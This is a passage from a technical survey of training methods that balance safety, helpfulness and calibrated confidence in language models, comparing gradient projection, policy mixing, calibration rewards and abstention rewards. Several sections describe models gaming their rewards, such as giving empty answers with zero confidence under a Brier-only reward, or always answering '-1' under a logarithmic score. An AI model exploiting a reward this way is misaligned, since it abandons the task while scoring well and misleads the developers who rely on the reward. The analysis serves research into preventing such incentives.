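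### Protecting general abilities during safety training

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned its other abilities, and some of those abilities then decline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA).

OGPSA protects the model's performance on two small reference datasets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss on each, using about 200 examples per dataset, and removes both directions from every safety gradient, even when there is no conflict. The trainer recomputes the reference gradients every few steps because they change as the model learns. Sun and colleagues prove that the projected gradient lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves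 both reference losses unchanged to first order.

The experiments tested OGPSA in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both stages, with 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject tests resistance to harmful requests, IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA and MMLU test knowledge.

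| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 | 73.50 |
| Safety data only | 95.53 | 51.94 | 0.53 | 72.14 |
| Safety data and 10,000 general examples | 73.16 | 56.93 | 3.49 | 70.86 |
| OGPSA | 97.14 | 63.96 | 3.03 | 70.64 |

OGPSA preserved instruction following almost completely without reducing safety on this test, although the MMLU score fell slightly more than it did without OGPSA. The trade-off was less favourable for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. OGPSA raised its IFEval score from 43.25 to 57.67, still well below the original 67.28, but lowered its safety scores from 99.87 to 94.48 on StrongReject and from 59.4 to 45.8 on WildChat.

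Sun and colleagues summarise the results as an average gain over the original model. OGPSA raised this gain from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. The average is misleading because it is the mean relative change over ten tests, so a rise from 1.90% to 3.28% on SimpleQA counts as a gain of 73%. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA added for Qwen, and for more than all of the 13.2 points it added for Llama.

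In a further experiment that trained Qwen with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score depended heavily on the reference data. Ordinary DPO lowered the score to 1.57. Protecting only the helpfulness direction gave 1.94, protecting only truthfulness gave 3.17, and protecting both gave 3.35. When the trainer never recomputed the reference gradients, the score was 1.50, so the outdated directions no longer protected SimpleQA performance.

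The StrongReject score also rose in this experiment, from 63.60 without projection to 72.64 with it. The proof cannot explain this gain, because to first order, removing part of the safety gradient can only slow the improvement in safety. The gain must come from the path training took over later steps, or from variation between runs.

Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without OGPSA, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the added general data. OGPSA processed only about a tenth more text than ordinary fine-tuning.

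### Protecting a layer's outputs

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of the network's layers rather than a loss. A linear layer multiplies an input vector k by a matrix of weights W. If a weight change Δ satisfies Δk = 0, then

$$(W+\Delta)k=Wk,$$

and the layer's output for that input stays the same. For example, if the second entry of every protected input is zero, the trainer can change the weights that multiply the second entry without affecting those inputs. Unlike a condition on gradients, this one holds for steps of any length.

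The NSPO method runs the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and records the inputs to each layer. It then restricts the safety gradient to directions along which these inputs have almost no component. The component is rarely exactly zero, so NSPO accepts any direction where it falls below a small threshold. The method therefore preserves the model's existing abilities only approximately, even on the recorded examples, and an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight can weaken this protection further.

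Niu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, using rewards from a safety classifier and no KL penalty. After training with NSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 0.5% of HarmBench prompts, down from 13.8%. Its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 74.80% to 75.05%, and its coding score hardly changed. W-DOOR, an earlier safety method, achieved almost the same HarmBench result but reduced MATH accuracy to 37.15%.

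Llama3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful replies on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. None of the seven general tests specifically measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, though a safety reward can also encourage such refusals.

NSPO increased the time per training step by 5% to 8% and peak memory by about 5% compared with GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO with the penalty took 26% to 28% longer per step than NSPO because the trainer must also run the reference model.

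When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, general performance improved but safety got worse, because the stronger protection restricted safety training more. This could be a serious limitation for honesty training. A statement of confidence after a mathematical answer probably depends on many of the same layer inputs as the answer, so protecting mathematics could block the change that the honesty reward is supposed to produce.

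### Agents that learn from rewards and advice

Yu and colleagues tested CORD on agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. The agents learned from a reward for success and from *distillation*, in which a teacher gives feedback on every token. The teacher was the same model with written advice about the task added to its input. Distillation produces a second gradient that can conflict with the first, although it is not a second reward. The two gradients conflicted in 48.2% of the 2,741 updates in one log.

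In the main experiments, CORD left the reward gradient unchanged and projected the distillation gradient only when the two conflicted. It computes both gradients from the current batch, so it needs no reference dataset. The table shows success rates for three existing training recipes, first without CORD and then with it. ALFWorld contains household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop contains shopping tasks.

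| Recipe | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4% → 77.9% | 55.8% → 59.4% |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0% → 80.9% | 64.8% → 64.5% |
| SDAR | 73.8% → 77.7% | 60.7% → 64.6% |

CORD produced its largest gain when added to GRPO+OPSD, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the distillation gradient in their version of that recipe does not depend on the probabilities the teacher assigns, so it contains no information from the teacher. The gradient raises the probability of every sampled token by the same rule, and since the average score is zero, its effect is mostly noise. Adding this noise apparently lowered performance on ALFWorld below the 71.3% that GRPO reached alone, and CORD more than reversed the loss. That is useful, but it is not evidence that CORD reconciled two informative signals.

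A second comparison, using the Skill-SD loss on WebShop, varied the projection rule and the distillation weight λ.

| Rule | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 55.75% | 56.75% |
| Protect reward, on conflict | 59.35% | 61.85% |
| Protect reward, always | 62.65% | 61.25% |
| Protect distillation, on conflict | 58.35% | 61.90% |
| Protect distillation, always | 38.90% | 62.10% |
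| PCGrad | 63.10% | 58.85% |

Protecting distillation at every step removes the reward gradient's entire component along the distillation gradient, even where the two agree. The amount removed does not shrink with λ, so a tiny distillation weight can still cause a large change. This may explain the collapse to 38.90%, but the same rule had the highest score at the larger weight.

Each result comes from a single training run, and runs seem to vary considerably. Yu and colleagues report two results for nominally the same setting, with λ = 0.005 and the reward protected on conflict. It reached 61.85% in the comparison above and 55.55% in another set of runs, a gap larger than most of CORD's gains. In some shorter runs with the SDAR recipe, the norm of the weighted distillation gradient was typically only about 1% of the reward gradient's, so projecting it could change the update by only about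 1%. A gain of several points from such a small change needs to be confirmed over many runs.

Computing separate gradients made the model update take an estimated 1.78 times as long. Generating the agents' actions takes most of the training time, so Yu and colleagues estimate that a full iteration would take about 1.2 times as long. Storing the second gradient also requires more memory.

### Projection combined with masking

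Masked rewards can still interfere through shared parameters, so Du and colleagues combined masks with PCGrad when they trained Qwen3-4B to use software tools. One reward measured the written reasoning's overlap with keywords from the question and the similarity of its neighbouring sentences. The other checked whether the tool calls had the right format and content. Neither objective had priority, and the trainer estimated both gradients from the current batch.

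The original model completed 15 of 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. After training, it completed 21 with masks alone, 23 with PCGrad alone, and 25 with both. Training with both shortened its reasoning slightly, from 1,762 to 1,664 tokens per query, while training with either one alone lengthened it.

The evidence for projection is thin because each figure comes from one run. Adding PCGrad to the masks raised successes on travel tasks from 1 to 6 out of 12, but lowered successes on all the other tasks together from 20 to 19. The gradients were close to perpendicular for most of training, and by the end the full method had accumulated more conflict than masking alone. That is possible even if each projection worked as intended, since removing a conflict from one update does not prevent the next pair of gradients from conflicting.

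Du and colleagues do not report PCGrad's computational overhead separately. A complete training run took about 36 hours on eight GPUs, and tool calls took up about 70% of that time.

### Conflict-averse training on preferences

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from weights that the developer assigns to the objectives, rather than protecting one objective. Its method, RACO, uses DPO with separate preference labels for each objective, so it needs no reward model.

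RACO builds on *conflict-averse gradient descent*. This begins with the weighted gradient g₀ and considers every update within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from it. It picks the one that does most for whichever objective would improve least. The result has the form

$$g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|},\qquad G_p=\sum_i p_i\,g_i,$$

where the method computes the correction weights p_i at each step. With equal weights, c = 0.4 and the two gradients from the PCGrad example, the update changes from (1.2, 0.4) to about (0.90, 0.80). The honesty return then rises at a rate of 0.11 instead of falling at 0.4, while the task's rate drops from 3.6 to 2.7.

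The correction can favour an objective that the developer considers minor, so RACO caps each correction weight p_i at the developer's weight for that objective. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7. RACO lowers the 0.7 to 0.2, so the minor objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. The cap has no effect if the correction depends entirely on one objective. Correction weights of 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.2, but dividing by ‖G_p‖ then restores the original correction.

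Chen and colleagues prove that RACO approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. If the losses are smooth and the step size η is small enough, the smallest squared gradient over T steps is at most

$$\frac{2\,\mathcal L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T},$$

where 𝓛_w(θ₀) is the weighted loss at the start. At such a point, no small step improves every objective to first order. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss seeks the same kind of point, and setting c to zero makes the bound tighter. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does not prevent convergence, but not that it leads to a better trade-off. The bound also has no term for the noise that comes from sampling batches.

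The evidence for a better trade-off comes from experiments. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries labelled for quality and conciseness. The two labels favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the pairs. They compared RACO with an ordinary weighted DPO loss and with AMoPO, a method that adapts the weights, at five settings of the developer's weights. RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models. Testing several settings makes the comparison stronger than testing only one, although they also tuned c for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

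The results were less uniform for helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model compared RACO's answers with those of each baseline, giving priority to harmlessness. With equal weights, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons across four models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it won between 53% and 77%.

RACO needs a separate gradient for each objective at every update. With two objectives, the correction adds little computation because it has a direct formula.

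### Training separate policies and combining them

A developer can avoid gradient conflicts by training a separate policy on each reward and combining the policies afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this by averaging the policies' weights or mixing their outputs.

For complete answers, one way of mixing outputs has an exact justification. Let π_T and π_H be the best policies for the task reward T and the honesty reward H under a KL penalty of strength β. Each is the reference policy reweighted exponentially by its reward, so if w is the task's weight, multiplying suitable powers of the two gives

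$$\pi_T^{\,w}\,\pi_H^{\,1-w}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(wT+(1-w)H)/\beta}.$$

After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, this is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards.

In the example with three replies, let the reference probabilities be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and β be 0.5. The task policy gives the correct and honest reply with probability 0.46, and the honesty policy gives it with probability 0.41. Combining the policies with equal weights raises the probability to 0.54, because both favour that reply. Choosing one of the policies at random for each question would give only 0.43.

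But language models write one token at a time, and mixing their next-token probabilities does not generally produce this distribution over complete answers. The formula also assumes that both policies have reached their optimum. Averaging the models' weights has no comparable justification, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights.

Sun and colleagues included weight averaging as a baseline for safety training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both training stages, the averaged model scored between the original and the safety-trained model on all ten tests. It scored higher than the safety-trained model on IFEval (60.44 against 51.94) but much lower on StrongReject (73.44 against 95.53), and OGPSA scored higher than the averaged model on both.

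Separate policies require a training run for each reward, but they let the developer change the balance between the rewards without training again. Mixing their outputs requires running every model for each token, while averaging their weights leaves only one model to run.

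## Experiments that reward correct answers and stated confidence together

Projection and separate policies are remedies for rewards that already conflict. A developer can also look for a second reward that never causes a worse answer to score higher overall than a better one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a reward for stated confidence. In its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model answers a question, analyzes in writing what might be wrong with the answer, and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

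### Scoring a stated probability

A *scoring rule* turns a stated confidence q and an outcome c (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) into a penalty S(q,c). The rule is *proper* if a model minimises its average penalty by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The *Brier score*, (q − c)², is proper. If an answer is right with probability 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. The plain distance |q − c| is not proper, because in the same example stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1 gives 0.30, so the model lowers its penalty by overstating its confidence.

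A proper scoring rule alone does not favor correct answers over wrong ones, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues confirmed this by taking a model they had trained for accuracy and training it further with the Brier score as its only reward. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### Why the best answer stays best

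RLCR adds the two rewards with equal weights:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term vanishes when the model states q = p, leaving an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. For example, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 0.4 chance earns 0.16, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0. The correctness reward alone is the same whatever confidence the model states, and adding the Brier term makes the expected reward highest when the model states the true probability.

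The guarantee depends on the weights. If correctness has weight 1 and the Brier term has weight k, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, has an expected reward of p − kp(1−p). This rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1, so RLCR's equal weights are exactly at the limit. With k = 2, an answer with a 0.25 chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.125, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

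### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1−q) for a wrong one. With equal weights, an answer with an honestly stated confidence then earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer with a 0.4 chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.27, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0. A genuine attempt has a higher expected reward than the wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 0.65.

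Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule preserves the incentive to be correct if and only if S(p,1) − S(p,0) never exceeds the weight of the correctness reward. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite weight is enough. With a weight of 5, for example, an answer that is certainly wrong would still earn a higher expected reward than one with a small chance of being correct, below about 1.8%.

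One experiment tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a random process with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. When the reward used the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, but when it used the logarithmic score, the model almost always answered "−1" with a confidence of 0.

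The collapse did not happen in a more realistic test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. A model trained with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. The incentive to give up still exists in theory, but training may never produce the behaviour that exploits it.

### Results on questions and mathematics

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A second set of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

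They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. This is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A model that always states its average accuracy would have an ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table therefore also gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns are averages over other datasets (six for HotpotQA training and five for mathematics).

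| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, then a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
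| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness, then a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration in both cases, with little or no loss of accuracy on the kind of question used in training. The accuracy gap on HotpotQA was 0.9 points, and each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Repeating the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gave gaps of 0.4 and 0.9 points. RLCR was slightly less accurate in all four comparisons, so it may reduce accuracy a little, although none of the gaps is convincing by itself.

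The separate classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the first model's reasoning and predicts whether its answer is right. It shares no trained weights with the model that answers, so it cannot affect that model's accuracy. On mathematics it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, but it transferred less well to other subjects. It also requires the developer to train and run two large models.

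Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only on correctness to write an analysis, its ECE fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Transfer to other datasets

When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, both models gave wrong names, but the correctness-only model's confidence was 100% and the RLCR model's was 25%. The difference was not always this clear. On SimpleQA, a set of similarly obscure questions, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.34 at 12% accuracy.

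On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model looked better calibrated than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.30. This was because it was almost always highly confident and about 91% of its answers were right. But its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR, so only RLCR's confidence helped identify mistakes.

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR averaged 56.2% accuracy on other datasets, compared with 53.9% for the model trained on correctness alone. Almost all of the difference came from mathematics. Correctness-only training lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.8% to 38.6%, while RLCR lowered it only to 45.4%. RLCR also scored six points higher on GSM8K. After training on mathematics instead, RLCR was slightly less accurate than the correctness-only model on other subjects.

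Damani and colleagues also tried training the model on 500 examples from a stronger model before RLCR, to teach it to write better analyses. On mathematics this lowered the ECE to 0.08 and raised the AUROC to 0.78. However, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, because the model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

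### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a calibration reward to a correctness reward creates a fundamental conflict, and offer a proof. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the model's confidence in the answer. For a given question, r is the average of R and c is now the average of φ. The calibration objective is −ℓ(c, r), where the loss ℓ grows as c rises above r. They assume that the model is overconfident (c > r) and that it is more confident when it is right, so Cov(R,φ) is positive. Under the Fisher metric, the inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is then

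$$-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)<0.$$

Training for accuracy makes right answers more common, and since these come with higher confidence, an already excessive average confidence rises further.

The trouble is that accuracy rises too. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues define the loss by comparing c with the model's own accuracy r, but when they take the gradient they differentiate only c, as if r were a fixed number. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. It restores the missing part for the squared loss (c − r)², which meets their assumptions:

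$$2(c-r)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big].$$

The variance of R is r(1−r), and the covariance is r(1−r) times the difference between the average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. That difference is at most 1, so the inner product is never negative for an overconfident model. Accuracy rises at least as fast as average confidence, and the gap between them closes.

Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Then the average confidence c is 0.85, the covariance is 0.025 and the variance is 0.25. The inner product is −0.0175 with a fixed target and +0.1575 with the moving target. The proposition therefore does not establish a conflict between accuracy and calibration as the paper defines them.

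RLCR compares each confidence with the outcome of that particular answer, so its Brier term needs a separate calculation. In the example, this term is −0.01 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. Its covariance with correctness is again +0.1575.

On its own, the Brier term favours wrong answers if the model's confidences in its right and wrong answers add up to less than 1. If a model states 0.5 when right and 0.3 when wrong, the term is −0.25 for right answers and −0.09 for wrong ones. This can happen even to an overconfident model if the question is hard enough, for example if the model is right only 10% of the time. Adding the correctness reward makes right answers score higher, with totals of 0.75 for right answers and −0.09 for wrong ones.

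The rewards do conflict if a trainer computes the accuracy of a group of rollouts, uses it as a fixed target for every stated confidence in the group, and applies the resulting reward to the whole output. With a target of 0.5 and squared error, the right answers in the first example earn −0.16 and the wrong ones −0.09. The covariance is −0.0175, the same value as in the original proof. Wrong answers earn more because their confidence happens to be closer to the average accuracy.

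### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

The method that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), uses such a target but masks the rewards and computes separate GRPO advantages for the answer and the stated confidence. The confidence reward is

$$-\big|q-\big(\lambda\,\bar R+(1-\lambda)R\big)\big|,$$

where R̄ is the accuracy of the eight rollouts for the question and λ is usually 0.5. The group's accuracy is a less noisy target than a single outcome, while the answer's own outcome teaches the model to distinguish between its attempts.

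The plain distance is not a proper scoring rule, so the paper's optimality theorem, which assumes a strictly proper rule, doesn't cover this reward. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and cannot tell which attempts are right. With λ = 0.5 and a large group, the targets are 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model does best by always stating 0.85. With λ = 1, the best confidence would be 0.7, which matches the model's accuracy.

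λ = 0.5 worked better than either extreme. For Qwen3-8B, average ECE on five sets of competition mathematics was 0.128 with λ = 0.5, 0.138 when the target was only the answer's own outcome, and 0.209 when it was only the group's accuracy. The next table compares DCPO with GRPO and RLCR. GRPO has two rows because asking for a confidence at the end of an answer lowered GRPO's accuracy. When the model was not asked for a confidence, Ma and colleagues used the probability of the whole generated response.

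| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no confidence requested | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, confidence requested | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than the first row and 0.9 points less accurate than the second. Compared with the second row, it was more accurate on MATH-500 and both AMC competitions (not shown separately), and less accurate only on the two AIME sets. Each AIME set has 30 problems but counts as much in the average as MATH-500, which has 500.

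Other results in the paper suggest that RLCR did reduce accuracy in these runs, while DCPO kept it at GRPO's level. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.3% with GRPO, 28.8% with RLCR and 36.5% with DCPO. With Qwen3-14B, the averages over the five tests were 64.3%, 59.8% and 64.5%, in the same order. With Qwen3-8B, the averages over three programming tests were 51.4%, 48.2% and 51.5%.

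The reason for this is less clear. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy on mathematics fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. But RLCR, which never separates the rewards, had an ECE of 0.139, so separation is not necessary for good calibration. Changing λ alone moved accuracy between 58.7% and 61.1%, even though masking keeps the confidence reward away from the words of the answer. Either λ affected the answers through the shared parameters, or accuracy varies by about that much between training runs.

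Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler form of masking. They took their model that had been fully trained on correctness alone, then trained only the analysis and the confidence, with the Brier score as the reward. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, and ECE fell to 0.08. The AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, so the model had mostly learned how confident to be on average. They suggest that a model already fully trained for accuracy may be a poor starting point.

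### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask it for separate confidences in its answer (a) and its reasoning (b). They start from RLCR's reward and subtract 0.4(a − b)² when the answer is right and 0.15b² when it is wrong. A right answer earns the most when the model is confident in both, and a wrong answer loses more when the model is confident in its reasoning.

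These additions make the reward slightly improper. For an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at an answer confidence of about 0.47 and a reasoning confidence of about 0.34. The answer with the highest expected reward is still the one most likely to be right. Since most models tend to be overconfident, lowering their stated confidence slightly may even help on unfamiliar questions.

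The table gives accuracy on tests similar to the training data, with the ECE in brackets. The Llama model had previously learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model and training data | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | 56.5% (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | 66.1% (0.15) |
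| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | 56.7% (0.25) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% (0.43) | 54.7% (0.07) | 55.1% (0.06) |

On other kinds of questions, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for RLCR. RL-ARC was also more accurate in all four cases, by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

Small tests again strongly affect the averages. RLCR's loss of 7.4 points with the Llama model comes mainly from AMC 2023, where it solved 18 of 40 problems and the correctness-only model solved 28. With Qwen2.5-7B, most of RL-ARC's lead over RLCR comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, RL-ARC scored 58%, close to RLCR's 57% and well below the correctness-only model's 64%.

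Lee and Lee tested where RL-ARC's calibration gains come from by randomly exchanging its confidences between questions, which keeps their overall distribution but breaks their link to individual answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain over RLCR came from stating lower or more varied confidences. On other kinds of question, the ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19, against 0.20 for RLCR, so the match between confidence and question mattered more. Even so, RL-ARC's AUROC on those questions was only 0.54, the same as RLCR's.

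### How accuracy can fall although the best answer stays best

Under RLCR's reward, a right answer never earns less than 0 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The total reward therefore cannot have a negative covariance with correctness on any question, and by the covariance law a small idealised step cannot lower accuracy there. But the reward does change how strongly the model learns from each question. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one:

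| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.8 |

With the correctness reward alone, a correct answer always earns 1 more than an incorrect one. Under RLCR, a model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems gets little extra reward for solving one.

If a model states its true success rate p on each question, RLCR maximises the average of p² rather than the average of p, which matters when the network cannot become good at every question. Suppose one policy is right half the time on each of two questions, while another is right 90% of the time on the first and 5% on the second. The first policy has higher accuracy (50% against 47.5%), but the second has a higher RLCR reward (0.41 against 0.25). The theorem still holds for each question separately. A shift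 towards easier questions would fit the results of Ma and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, where RLCR matched GRPO on MATH-500 and fell behind on AIME.

Normalisation may add to the problem. If four rollouts are all wrong and state confidences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. When the reward applies to the whole output, a difference of 0.1 in confidence therefore makes the last rollout's reasoning much less likely. If correctness were the only reward, this group would have no effect. Damani and colleagues left out the division, but Ma and colleagues include it in their formulas for GRPO and DCPO. DCPO's separate advantages protect the reasoning from this noise, which could explain its better accuracy even if the gradients don't fundamentally conflict.

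The experiments differ in other ways that may matter. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per question, and the other two groups sampled 8. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, they found no loss on MATH-500 (59.8% with RLCR and 59.2% with a reward for correctness only), while Lee and Lee found a loss of seven points with the same model and test. Damani and colleagues also used a training set twice as large. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 64% of MATH-500 in the experiments by Lee and Lee and about 85% in those by Ma and colleagues, so even two models with the same name may not be comparable.

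Variation between runs could explain some of the remaining differences. When Lee and Lee varied the strengths of their two extra penalties, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% without a consistent pattern. RLCR's 54.8% and the correctness-only model's 56.9% both fall within that range.

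## Experiments that reward declining to answer

A model that states its confidence still answers every question, but a developer may prefer it to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Developers usually teach this with a reward that takes one value for a right answer, another for declining and a third for a wrong answer.

### One number sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns a, and a wrong answer earns −λ. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − λ(1−p), so answering pays more than declining only if

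$$p>\frac{\lambda+a}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being correct is above 0.5. Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer to 3 raises this threshold to 0.75. Keeping the penalty at 1 and raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow on recognition systems that may reject an input.

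Without a KL penalty, all that matters is how far the reward for declining lies along the way from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one, and that fraction is the threshold. It therefore determines both how many questions the model attempts and how many false answers it gives. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of three kinds of question, on which its chances of being right are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

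| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 3% | 67% |

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The last two columns give the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

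| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

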